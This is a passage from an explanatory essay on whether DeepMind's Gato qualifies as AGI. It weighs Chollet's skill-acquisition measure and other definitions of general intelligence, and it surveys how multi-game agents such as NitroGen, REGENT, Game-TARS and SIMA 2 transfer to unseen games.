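points. Here d is the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the situation that the demonstrations cover worst and the nearest demonstrated one, and λ is a constant that they set to 10. If the demonstrations cover every situation, d is 0 and the agent does as well as the demonstrator. In an episode of 100 steps, however, the formula already gives 100 points when d is about 0.001. At that value it guarantees nothing, because the agent can't lose more than all the points there are. The agent often does much better in practice than this worst case, but the theorem promises success only where the demonstrations leave almost nothing uncovered.

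Longer contexts and better retrieval don't remove this limit, which *REGENT* shares with Gato, because it comes from the training method rather than the network. Reed and colleagues trained Gato purely by imitation for simplicity, and wrote that in principle the same kind of network could also learn from rewards. Gato's short context, by contrast, resulted from the team's 2022 hardware and design.

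### How Gato does on the four tests

Gato brings earlier training to a new task, just as people bring earlier experience, so it counts for little that Gato fails a test that requires starting with no prior knowledge. On the Atari game Boxing, a network with no earlier training even did better than the pretrained Gato.

Gato's record on unseen tasks is mixed. Networks like Gato, pretrained without data from cartpole, assembly or the apple task, learned all three through fine-tuning, and they learned faster because of their pretraining on other tasks. This counts as a pass, although the pretraining included close relatives of each task. Without fine-tuning, Gato's one clear success was stacking new block shapes, which it did about half the time. Demonstrations in the prompt did not significantly improve its performance in new environments.

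The amount of data varied just as widely. Ten episodes for a new set of blocks is very little, and a system that could learn every new task from so few would pass the little-data test. Five hundred demonstrations for a new stacking order is a lot, given how much stacking was already in Gato's training data. Even the small numbers don't include the far longer training of the specialists that supplied most of the demonstrations.

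Of the four tests, Gato most clearly fails the no-engineer test, which is also the closest to Greene's complaint that Gato could not learn new things by itself. It depended on people for every held-out task. For example, it could not have started learning the platform game until somebody had recorded a player reaching the princess.

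## Whether general intelligence means learning new skills efficiently

Gato's trouble with new tasks counts against calling it AGI only if general intelligence requires learning new tasks well. The most detailed argument for this requirement comes from François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills.

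### Why skill is poor evidence

Chollet starts from the claim that developers can make a system skilled at any task they know in advance by building in knowledge of the task. For example, the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, developed methods useful only for chess and similar board games. Developers can also produce skill with data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a good action for each of a vast number of game situations and, in a new situation, looks up the closest stored one. It could master any video game for which its developers can generate unlimited play, but it would hardly generalise.

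His example from practice is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of playing the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

This part of the argument is strongest for games, where computers can easily generate practice, and weaker where data are scarce. Chollet himself cites a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough to teach a network to drive a car by ordinary supervised learning. If nobody can obtain enough data for a task, skill at that task is better evidence that a system generalises.

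In people, skill is usually evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, and could presumably learn many other things in the same way. If a program got its skill some other way, we can't infer that it could learn other things too. Chollet attributes the intelligence behind a hand-written chess program to the engineer, since the program records the result of the engineer's thinking.

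Adding more tasks doesn't help if the developers know them all beforehand, because they can then prepare the system for each one. This applies to Gato's 604 tasks. Chollet therefore wants to test systems on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. Gato's four held-out tasks meet only half of this condition, because they were new to the network but Reed and colleagues chose them from collections they already knew.

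Tasks can also be new to different degrees. Chollet uses *local generalisation* for handling new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs the system hasn't seen before. *Broad generalisation* means coping with unforeseen situations across a field of activity without further human help, as a robot would have to do to make coffee in any kitchen. *Extreme generalisation* means handling tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. Gato's stacking of blocks with new shapes was probably closest to local generalisation.

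Chollet does not think any system, people included, is general in an absolute sense. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points but bad at finding the longest. They can pack shapes in two dimensions and, with more difficulty, in three, but not in four. He therefore measures generality against the range of tasks that people can handle, and thinks researchers should compare how efficiently machines and people acquire skills within that range.

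### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Chollet's formula measures the information in a string s by H(s), the length of the shortest program that prints s. A string of a trillion zeros has a small H because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. H(s | b) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when it can use b. If b contains most of s, H(s | b) is small.

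Take a learner and a task, and let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough to pass a test. The learner's *priors* are

P = [H(S) − H(S | A₀)] / H(S),

where A₀ is the learner before it starts on the task. P is 0 if the learner contains nothing useful for the task and 1 if it contains the whole solution. For a pretrained network, whatever pretraining taught it about the task counts as priors.

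*Experience* is what the learner receives afterwards:

E = (1 / H(S)) · Σ_t [H(S | A_t) − H(S | A_t, d_t)].

Here A_t is the learner at step t, and d_t is the data it receives at that step. Each term measures the useful information in the data that the learner does not yet have. If a slow learner has to see the same thing a hundred times before absorbing it, all hundred exposures add to E.

*Generalisation difficulty* concerns the gap between training and test:

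G = H(S | R, A₀) / H(S),

where R is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. G is the share of the solution that is still missing when one already has R and the initial learner. (Chollet's prose describes it as the share that these two explain, but his formula gives the share that they leave unexplained.)

He illustrates the gap with points on a line. The point at −0.75 is labeled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labeled "true". A very short program can get both right with the rule "true if above zero", but the rule fails on the next point, which is at −0.1 and labeled "true". A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The shortest solution for the first two points had discarded information about their positions that was useful for labeling the third.

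Chollet then puts the three quantities together. The intelligence of a learner is

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ_C p(C) · G / (P + E)].

The symbol θ is the skill level that counts as a pass, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. C is a possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only courses after which the learner passes, so a learner that often fails gets less credit.

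In an example with invented numbers, two agents learn the same game and reach the same passing score. The shortest program that plays the game well enough is 1,000 bits long, and each agent starts with 200 of those bits, so P = 0.2. G is 0.5 for both agents, ω and θ are 1, and both agents always pass.

The fast agent plays ten episodes. Each contains 80 useful bits that it lacks, and it absorbs them all at once. Its experience is 10 × 80 / 1,000 = 0.8, and its score is

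0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

The slow agent plays a million episodes. On average each contains 8 useful bits that it lacks, but it absorbs only one bit every 1,250 episodes, so the same information keeps counting as new. Its experience is 1,000,000 × 8 / 1,000 = 8,000, and its score is

0.5 / (0.2 + 8,000) ≈ 0.00006.

The slow agent played 100,000 times as many episodes, but the fast agent's score is only about 8,000 times as high, because the formula counts useful information that the learner lacked rather than episodes. An episode adds nothing to E if it contains nothing useful or repeats what the agent has already absorbed. In practice, a million episodes would probably cover more of the test's content, which would reduce G for the slow agent and lower its score further.

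Suppose another agent has already trained on very similar games and starts with 900 of the 1,000 bits. It learns the other 100 in two episodes, so P = 0.9 and E = 0.1. Its G can't be above 0.1, because it was missing only 100 bits. If G is 0.05, the score is 0.05 / 1 = 0.05. That is a tenth of the fast agent's score, even though this agent needed fewer episodes, because it had little left to learn. Gato was in much the same position when it learned to stack new block shapes.

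### Why nobody can calculate the score

No computer program can work out H for every string. To show that a program is the shortest one that prints a string, you have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run for ever, and there is no general method for telling which ones will eventually stop. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of H for all strings.

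The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Gurevich shows that this matters in a ratio, though Chollet treats it as harmless because changing the language changes H by at most a constant. Suppose that in one language the fraction for generalisation difficulty has a numerator of 1 and a denominator of 100, so the difficulty is 0.01. In another language both lengths might be a million bits greater, which would make the difficulty 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1, and move the same task from almost the easiest possible to almost the hardest.

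Gurevich accepts that agreeing on a single language with as little built-in knowledge as possible would work in principle. He also thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on the mathematics, which can serve as inspiration instead. That seems right, because the formula states precisely what a fair comparison has to control for but can't supply a measurement.

In practice, Chollet recommends comparing how much experience systems with similar priors need to reach a fixed level of skill. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle comes with about three solved examples, and the test-taker must work out the rule and draw the answer for a new grid. He kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the series, uses games instead.

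Chollet designed the puzzles to need only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or very early in life. It includes the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals, along with a basic sense of number and space. He left out language and other learned symbols, even arrows, because a test-taker who already knew them would have an advantage unrelated to learning ability.

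### What people bring to a new game

The platform game of Dubey and colleagues shows why equal priors matter so much. They hid what the objects were in the larger version of the game, and also changed it in several other ways.

| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Screen turned on its side, so that things fall sideways | About 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys reversed | About 3 minutes |
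| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks for objects, hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions matter more than specific knowledge, such as what a key is for. These assumptions include that things which stand out are worth visiting and that things which look alike behave alike. The times support this conclusion less clearly than they seem to, because the two slowest versions each combine two changes. Hiding what the objects were by replacing them with plain blocks added 2.5 minutes, bringing the time to 4.3 minutes. Decoys then added another 3.4 minutes. Making every platform look different added 2.9 minutes. All of these assumptions helped a good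 deal, and the differences between them are fairly small.

The untrained reinforcement learning agent also played altered versions of the smaller game. It slowed significantly only when similar things no longer looked alike, which nearly doubled the number of steps it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the design of its network, which treats similar patches of an image the same way wherever they appear. Its designers had built in one of the assumptions that people use, even though the agent had no experience.

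People finished the small game with less than a thousandth of the button presses the agent needed, but by Chollet's definition this doesn't make them a thousand times as intelligent, because they started with much more prior knowledge. The same caution applies to other comparisons of human and machine learning speed, including those on Atari games. A machine trained on text about thousands of games may instead start with more prior knowledge than people do.

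Priors can also mislead a learner. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues placed a princess in view and hid rewards in the seemingly empty space around her. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. Because a learner's assumptions suit some tasks and not others, Chollet defines intelligence relative to a particular range of tasks.

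### Other definitions of general intelligence

Is a young child as intelligent as an adult? The child learns quickly but knows little. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter raise this question in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) to bring out an old disagreement over whether intelligence is what someone can do now or what they could learn to do. They reviewed many existing definitions and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their mathematical version is

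Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which could be a game, a puzzle or any other situation a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

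The formula has no separate term for learning, but an agent must still learn to do well across environments, because it isn't told which one it is in. Legg and Hutter give the example of a player who guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If they are strongly biased, a player who notices can switch to zero or two and win more often. A player who never changes the guess will do well with some coins and badly with others.

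A slow learner also loses the reward it could have earned while still learning. In this respect the definition is closer to Chollet's than its emphasis on achieving goals might suggest. The main difference is that the definition does not penalize priors. Two agents that behave identically get the same score, even if one needed a century of training beforehand.

This score also can't be calculated exactly, because K is the same kind of quantity as Chollet's H. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes a practical test hard to build. Another difficulty is the weight the score gives to simple environments. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification but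 welcomes the idea that intelligence is successful decision-making across many environments.

Researchers still use the measure as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AI progress as an increase in a hypothetical Legg–Hutter score, and adds that two agents with similar scores may be good at very different things. We could not tell from the score alone whether an agent did badly because it learned slowly or for some other reason.

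Most later definitions of AGI compare machines directly with people. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definition doesn't mention learning, so a system that had all the necessary skills from the start could meet it, provided the work did not change too much.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes the scale's six levels, which run from no AI at level 0 to systems that outperform all humans at level 5. Morris and colleagues say a general system should be able to learn new skills, but unlike Chollet, they don't measure intelligence by how efficiently it does so.

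Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI as being as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult, and base their tests on a psychological theory of human mental abilities. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, these tests found AI systems strong in tasks that depend on knowledge but very weak in abilities such as long-term memory storage. The definition therefore requires a system to take in and keep new information. This is only part of learning a new task, since someone can remember the rules of a game and still play it badly.

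A newer Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), gives learning a larger role. It lists ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and learning. Learning includes acquiring skills through practice, by watching others and from rewards. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system's scores on each faculty with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They think a robust system should keep learning after its developers have finished training it, and retain what it learns, but they note that good tests of learning are still scarce.

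### Whether Gato's poor learning rules it out

Gato generally cannot learn new tasks efficiently, although it did adapt quickly to new block shapes. Whether this means it is not AGI depends on whether AGI is defined as requiring efficient learning.

| Definition | Is learning new tasks required? | Does poor learning alone show that Gato is not AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Yes, and efficiently | Yes, if AGI means human-level efficiency |
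| Legg and Hutter | In effect, because the environment is unknown | Not without a pass mark, which they don't set |
| OpenAI's charter | Not mentioned | No |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, as part of a wide range of abilities | Probably, at the higher levels |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | In part, through memory for new information | Only if Gato also fails to retain information |
| Burnell and colleagues | Yes, as one of ten faculties | Yes, if it learns worse than people do |

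Gato isn't AGI under any of these definitions, but often for simpler reasons than its poor learning. Under OpenAI's charter, it doesn't qualify because it can't do most valuable work. Its poor learning would disqualify it only if most valuable work involved tasks for which nobody could have trained the system. This is plausible for jobs in which the tools and customers keep changing, but people who think broad enough training would be sufficient deny it.

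Chollet's definition also raises the problem of what to test, because it separates a learner from the program it produces. A training algorithm is a learner, while a finished network that plays one game is a product, and Chollet locates intelligence in the learner. Gato with its weights fixed is mostly a product, since it learned very little from demonstrations in its prompt. It counts as a learner when combined with its fine-tuning procedure, although people have to run that procedure. Chollet also argues that general intelligence is a matter of degree. His definition supports the claim that Gato is much less generally intelligent than a person, but someone else must choose the threshold for a yes-or-no verdict.

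The choice of definition has mattered more for later systems. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim passed only under a definition based on performance. It failed under definitions based on learning efficiency and on human mental abilities, and the result under the economic definition was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so others might score them differently. The systems have also changed since, though better systems won't remove the disagreement about what to measure.

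### Is it true only by definition?

If intelligence is defined as efficient learning, no experiment could show that a system that learns poorly is intelligent. Chollet partly accepts this, writing that many definitions may be valid and that he offers his own because it is useful for research. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told Gurevich that he wanted to know what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model describes, and doubted that any model could fit the broad everyday idea of intelligence. Gurevich shares this doubt, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

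The requirement predates Chollet. Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. The book's description of AGI, quoted by Burnell and colleagues, includes learning to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was created. Some much older definitions of human intelligence that Legg and Hutter collected include the same requirement, such as one psychologist's "the capacity to acquire capacity".

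Some earlier usage put more weight on what a system can do. In 1997, Mark Gubrud used the term AGI for systems that could acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that people could use in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Past usage shows that Greene's demand for learning was reasonable, but not that everyone must accept his definition.

A better defence is to set the word aside and predict how systems will perform. Systems that learn new skills efficiently will cope with tasks nobody prepared them for, and training on a great many tasks won't be enough on its own. This prediction could turn out to be false, so it isn't true by definition. It would matter even to someone who doesn't care whether a system deserves to be called AGI.

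### Does it matter how a system gets its results?

Someone who needs a program to read one type of medical scan may not care whether it learned from a hundred scans or a hundred million. Burnell and colleagues likewise judge a system by what it can accomplish and leave open how it does so. Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when people want only the task exactly as specified, but he objects to using it for systems that must deal with changes. Legg and Hutter give the example of a change to the rules of chess, after which Kasparov would still be a formidable player but Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

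The objection is harder to answer when it concerns priors. In the invented example, the agent that had trained on related games learned the new one in two episodes but got a tenth of the fast agent's score. Most users would prefer the agent with the related training. Chollet can reply that its head start is weak evidence of how it would do on a task unlike its earlier ones. This is a good reply if the head start helps with only a few games, but it is less convincing if pretraining has given the agent knowledge that helps with thousands of future tasks. The formula still lowers the agent's score on each of those tasks for having that knowledge, even though people rely on the same kind of knowledge to learn quickly.

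Using less data doesn't always save money or time. A million episodes in a simulator may cost less than ten on a real robot that can break. Chollet recognises this and suggests that other versions of his definition could count computing power, time, energy or risk. He chose to measure information because he thought it was the most useful option for AI research at the time.

Under both approaches, evaluators have to decide what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would test a model together with its tools and its harness, the software that passes it observations and carries out its actions. They admit that the same model can then seem more intelligent with a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. And if developers write the harness after seeing a particular game, the result partly measures their own understanding of the game, as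 it did with the hand-written chess program.

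## Agents trained on many games and tested on new ones

The evidence that Gato struggles with new Atari games comes from a single test, on Boxing. Other teams have since trained agents on larger gameplay datasets and tested them on a wider range of new games.

### What could carry over to a new game

An agent trained on hundreds of games might already be able to find walls, doors and enemies on a screen. It might also have useful control habits, such as pressing W to walk forward, and a rough idea of what games reward, such as staying alive and reaching exits. Some of these abilities can carry over to a new game without the others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that a goal such as gathering a resource makes sense in many games, but an agent still has to recognise the resource in the new game and find the right controls.

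They also describe an experiment that compared 120 training set-ups, which differed in the amount of game data, the variety of worlds and the size of the network. The agents first learned to handle the interface, which helped in many different worlds. What they learned later helped only in the training worlds and similar ones. Training on a wider variety of worlds also did little to help in worlds very different from those used in training. If this pattern is typical, training on more games mainly teaches an agent to use the controls and whatever new games have in common with the old ones.

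A study of game videos also suggests that knowledge of controls carries over well to new games. In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model to infer a player's key presses and mouse movements from video of the screen. It outperformed models that specialised in single games, and it worked on games outside its training data. Inferring actions is easier than playing, because the model receives the frames that follow each action and doesn't have to choose the action itself.

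Control habits learned in training can also cause errors. *Game-TARS* (2025), a ByteDance paper on an agent trained on about 500 games, reports that the model might press the space bar to jump even when its instructions named a different key. The team therefore changed the keys at random during training. "Move forward" might be W in one recording and X in another, and the model had to use the prompt to find the current key. The team also rescaled mouse movements at random, so the model had to infer the mouse's sensitivity from the effects of its recent movements. The team thus deliberately trained a small case of in-context learning.

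Reed and colleagues compared their pretrained networks with one that started from random weights. Any good test of transfer needs such a comparison, because otherwise a good score might only mean that the game was easy or that the fine-tuning data were plentiful.

### Fine-tuning on a held-out game

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 200 million weights on 41 Atari games and held out five others. The training data contained 4.1 billion steps of play, recorded from agents at every stage of learning, from beginner to expert. Unlike Gato's developers, Lee and colleagues could keep the recordings of poor play, because their sequences also included rewards and the return (here, the total reward still to come).

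To avoid imitating the bad play, the network needs something to aim for. At each step, the network predicts a probability for every return R from −20 to 100. A formula then shifts these probabilities towards high returns:

log P(R | expert play) = log P(R) + 10 · (R + 20) / 120 + constant

A return of 100 gets a bonus of 10, and a return of 40 gets a bonus of 5. This difference multiplies the odds of a return of 100 relative to a return of 40 by e⁵ ≈ 148. The program draws a return from the adjusted probabilities, and the network chooses an action to match. The program seldom draws an impossible score, because a return that started out a million times less likely than the others stays unlikely even with the largest bonus.

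On the 41 training games, this network averaged 126% of human performance, leaving out the best and worst quarters of its results. The recordings it learned from had averaged 101%. On 31 of the games, it also beat a network with the same design that was trained only to imitate the recordings.

For the held-out games, the team fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on 1% of each game's recordings, without selecting for good play. They put this amount at a million steps in one place and about 500,000 in another, or roughly 19 and 9 hours of play. On all five games, the pretrained transformer did better than every other method they tried, and larger versions adapted better than smaller ones.

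This is more encouraging for transfer between Atari games than Gato's single result, but Lee and colleagues left out the most useful comparison, which was to train the same transformer from scratch on the 1%. Their only from-scratch model used a different algorithm, conservative Q-learning, which learns to estimate the value of actions from recorded play. That algorithm did better when it was pretrained on other Atari games. The transformer might have beaten the from-scratch model without any pretraining of its own, so the experiment doesn't show how much pretraining helped it.

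Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *NitroGen*, with a different agent and far more data. They collected videos in which players show a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. A program read the buttons from these pictures with about 96% accuracy per frame, and the team masked the pictures so that the agent couldn't copy from them. In this way they gathered 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games without paying anyone to record it. Fifteen games with over 1,000 hours each make up more than a third of the total.

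The team pretrained NitroGen by imitation on everything except one game. They then fine-tuned it on that game and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same data from that game, with the same computing budget. They did this for two games, a roguelike, which generates new levels for each attempt, and a 3D action role-playing game.

Pretraining improved task completion by an average of 10% in the roguelike and 25% in the role-playing game across different amounts of data. With 30 hours of data from the role-playing game, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks that depended on the game's own mechanics.

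These are relative gains:

relative gain = (pretrained score − from-scratch score) / from-scratch score

For example, if the network trained from scratch completed 40% of the combat tasks, a gain of 52% would bring the pretrained network to about 61%. If it completed only 10%, the same gain would bring the pretrained network to about 15%.

The results fit the experiment with 120 training set-ups. Fighting and movement are similar across many action games, so earlier practice helps with them, but it helps little with something that only one game has. Magne and colleagues also think the role-playing game benefited more than the roguelike because its genre was better represented in the training data. Action role-playing games supplied over a third of the hours.

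Thirty hours was a small amount of data by the team's standards, and it isn't vastly more than people need, since a person may take several hours of attempts to complete one of these tasks. But unlike a person, who can learn by making those attempts, NitroGen had to learn from recordings of someone else's play. It also chooses its actions from a single frame, so it has no memory during play of what it tried a minute earlier.

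### Using demonstrations without retraining

Fine-tuning requires somebody to run a new round of training for every game. REGENT, the agent of Sridhar and colleagues that looks up similar situations in demonstrations, avoids this. The retrieved situations go into its transformer in order of closeness, each with the demonstrator's action and the reward just before it. REGENT then mixes the transformer's choice of action with the action from the closest demonstrated situation:

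π(s) = e^(−10d) · π_copy(s) + (1 − e^(−10d)) · π_network(s).

Here s is the current situation, and d is its distance from the closest demonstrated one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each π is a rule for choosing actions. π_copy repeats the demonstrator's action, and π_network uses the transformer's output. Copying gets a weight of 0.90 at a distance of 0.01 but only 0.05 at 0.3, where the action depends almost entirely on the transformer.

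During pretraining, the transformer learns to use the retrieved examples. For each recorded situation, the team retrieved similar ones from other recordings of the same task and trained the transformer to predict the expert's action. The training data came from 145 environments, with 100,000 steps from each.

JAT, the open follow-up to Gato, adapted much worse than REGENT even though it had trained on five to ten times as much data and had 193 million weights to REGENT's 139 million. The researchers couldn't compare REGENT with Gato directly because Gato isn't publicly available, so they used JAT as a stand-in, saying that it performs similarly to Gato.

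JAT may also be a fairly weak baseline. Its developers acknowledge in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* that they didn't always imitate the best available agent for each task. They also think their simple method for balancing easy tasks against hard ones only partly worked. A better-trained successor to Gato might have adapted more successfully.

A second comparison used ProcGen, a collection of simple games that generate their own levels. REGENT trained on 12 of these games and did better on unseen ones than the multi-trajectory transformer, which has almost three times as many weights. Both agents learn from demonstrations in their context, but the multi-trajectory transformer takes in whole recordings rather than the selected moments REGENT uses. This was a stronger test than the comparison with JAT because both agents were designed for the same purpose.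 The result suggests that choosing relevant examples can make up for a smaller network and less training.

Lee and colleagues used at least 50 times as many recorded steps from each new Atari game as REGENT did. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, since REGENT's examples came from experts and Lee and colleagues' data included beginners' play. The two games REGENT failed at, Space Invaders and Stargunner, are among the five that Lee and colleagues held out.

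Luo and colleagues point out that looking up similar situations can also fail because two moments can look alike but need different actions if the rules, the objective or the player's possessions have changed. In the larger platform game of Dubey and colleagues, for instance, the right move near the door depends on whether the player already has the key, so an agent that compares only pictures could retrieve the wrong example.

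### Playing a new game straight away

Some newer agents can attempt a new game without demonstrations. Game-TARS, for example, starts from a model already trained on text and pictures, so people can explain the rules and controls to it in words. Its game data include recordings of players who described their thinking aloud. When old frames no longer fit in its context, the software keeps the agent's written thoughts about them. These thoughts can cover more than 2,000 steps.

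The ByteDance team tested the agent on four browser games that were not in its training data and compared it with at least four people who were new to the games. The agent beat the people at Jump-Only, where a player completes as many levels as possible in 20 seconds, and at Airplane Flying. The team described the agent's results as near-human or better on most of the games.

The way they scored the games makes this result hard to interpret. They ran the agent at least five times on each game and reported only its best result, which favours inconsistent players. An agent that completes a level in 30% of its runs has a probability of

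1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

of completing it at least once in five. The team reported the best human scores too, so the method didn't favour only the agent. But it says little about how well the agent usually plays, and with so few people the human score depends a lot on who happened to take part.

The team also paused the games while the agent was choosing its next action. Such pauses can affect which agent scores higher, as Luo and colleagues found when they compared two other agents. With the games paused, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52.1 points and a much smaller agent called Gamer averaged 33.9. When the games kept running, GPT-5.6 Sol dropped to 17.6 because its choices often came too late, while Gamer dropped only to 29.5.

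Game-TARS also played unfamiliar maps in a version of the shooting game Doom. On almost all of them, it scored higher than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, three leading general models of 2025. It also did well in MiniWorld, a simple 3D simulator in which an agent finds objects and avoids obstacles. These results suggest that practice on games gave Game-TARS abilities that the general models lacked, but the models differed in many other ways that could also explain the gap.

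A test in Minecraft comes closer to isolating the effect of other games. Adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games raised the agent's success rate there from 42% to 65%. Also adding pictures, text and recordings of other computer work raised it to 72%. The training data included Minecraft, however, so this is evidence that other games help with tasks in a familiar game, but it doesn't measure how much they help with an unfamiliar one.

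DeepMind's SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025) also plays through the screen, keyboard and mouse. The team fine-tuned a small version of Google's Gemini model on data from seven commercial games and three research environments, most of it from human players. To keep the model's existing abilities, such as conversation and reasoning, they mixed in some of Gemini's original training data.

The team's main tests on new games used ASKA, a survival game held out of training, and 50 Minecraft tasks, each with 15 starting configurations. They also tried the agent in The Gunk, a story-driven game, and in worlds created by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from text or pictures, but assessed its performance there only qualitatively.

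The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 generalises robustly to new environments and is much better overall than SIMA 1, which could follow only short instructions and often failed in new situations. But the comparison doesn't show how much training on many games helped, because SIMA 2 also gained the knowledge and reasoning of a Gemini model.

SIMA 2's gameplay data included no recordings of Minecraft, but Gemini had already learned the game's objects and vocabulary from the large amount published about it. The team chose Minecraft for that reason, to test whether the agent could use this knowledge to act in the game. SIMA 2's results in Minecraft therefore don't meet the unseen-task test. ASKA is a better candidate because it came out only in June 2024, although Gemini's training data may still have included information about it.

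### Agents that collect their own data

Gato could not improve through its own attempts. RoboCat, which Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) built on Gato's design to control robot arms, can do so with help. Its developers trained it on 240 tasks and then used the following procedure to teach it 13 more:

1. People steer a robot arm to record between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations of a new task.
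2. Engineers fine-tune a copy of RoboCat on these demonstrations.
3. The copy practises the task on its own and records its attempts.
4. Engineers add the demonstrations and attempts to the original data and train a new RoboCat on all of it.

The new version should then be able to do both the old and the additional tasks, whereas fine-tuning alone can make a network forget the old ones.

RoboCat receives a picture of the result it should produce, so even failed attempts are useful for training. If the arm is supposed to put an apple in a bowl but drops it on the table, the recording still shows how to reach the scene in its final image. The team could therefore train on it with that image as the goal.

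The researchers also had to automate the practice. They trained a separate network to recognise success, using recordings in which people had marked when the task was complete. To reset the table, they let the robot practise tasks that undo each other, such as inserting an object and then removing it.

Bousmalis and colleagues found that RoboCat adapted to new tasks more efficiently as its training data became more varied. It could also learn to control a robot with a three-fingered hand that was not part of its original training. They showed only one full round of the procedure, so it is unclear whether further rounds would continue to help. People also had to demonstrate every new task before the robot could start practising.

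SIMA 2 can learn skills in a new game without those demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the attempts. SIMA 2 then improves by training on this experience. The SIMA Team reports that the agent learned new skills this way, including in worlds generated by Genie 3. The team describes this as learning "from scratch", but the agent has already learned from Gemini's pretraining and from other games.

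Of the agents in this section, SIMA 2 comes closest to meeting Greene's demand for a system that obtains its own data. Engineers still have to set up the loop and connect it to the game. The agent also depends on the scoring model, which could reward the wrong actions if it misinterprets a mechanic in a new game.

The supply of training games can be partly automated. In Game2Player, a 2026 system from Luo and colleagues, one agent adapted web games into 568 practice environments while other agents tried to play them. Training on 307 hours of this play raised a model's progress on a separate game benchmark from 30.0% to 53.1%.

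### What each comparison measured

The tests are hard to rank because they used different amounts of data and different opponents.

| Agent | What the developers held out | Data from the new game or task | Gain | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Five Atari games | 500,000 to a million steps per game | Best result on all five | Other pretrained networks, and a different algorithm trained from scratch |
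| RoboCat | 13 robot tasks | 100 to 1,000 demonstrations per task, then its own attempts | More efficient adaptation | RoboCat with less varied training |
| REGENT | Meta-World tasks, Atari and ProcGen games | A few demonstrations, or about 10,000 steps in Atari | Better overall, with two Atari failures | JAT with fine-tuning, and the multi-trajectory transformer |
| NitroGen | Two games, one at a time | 30 hours in the test of task types | 5% to 52%, depending on the task | The same network trained from scratch on the same data |
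| Game-TARS | Browser games, Doom and MiniWorld | Rules and controls in the prompt for the browser games | Near-human or better on most browser games | Human beginners in the browser games, general models in Doom |
| SIMA 2 | ASKA, Minecraft, The Gunk and Genie 3 worlds | No recorded play before self-improvement | Better overall than SIMA 1 | SIMA 1 and human players |

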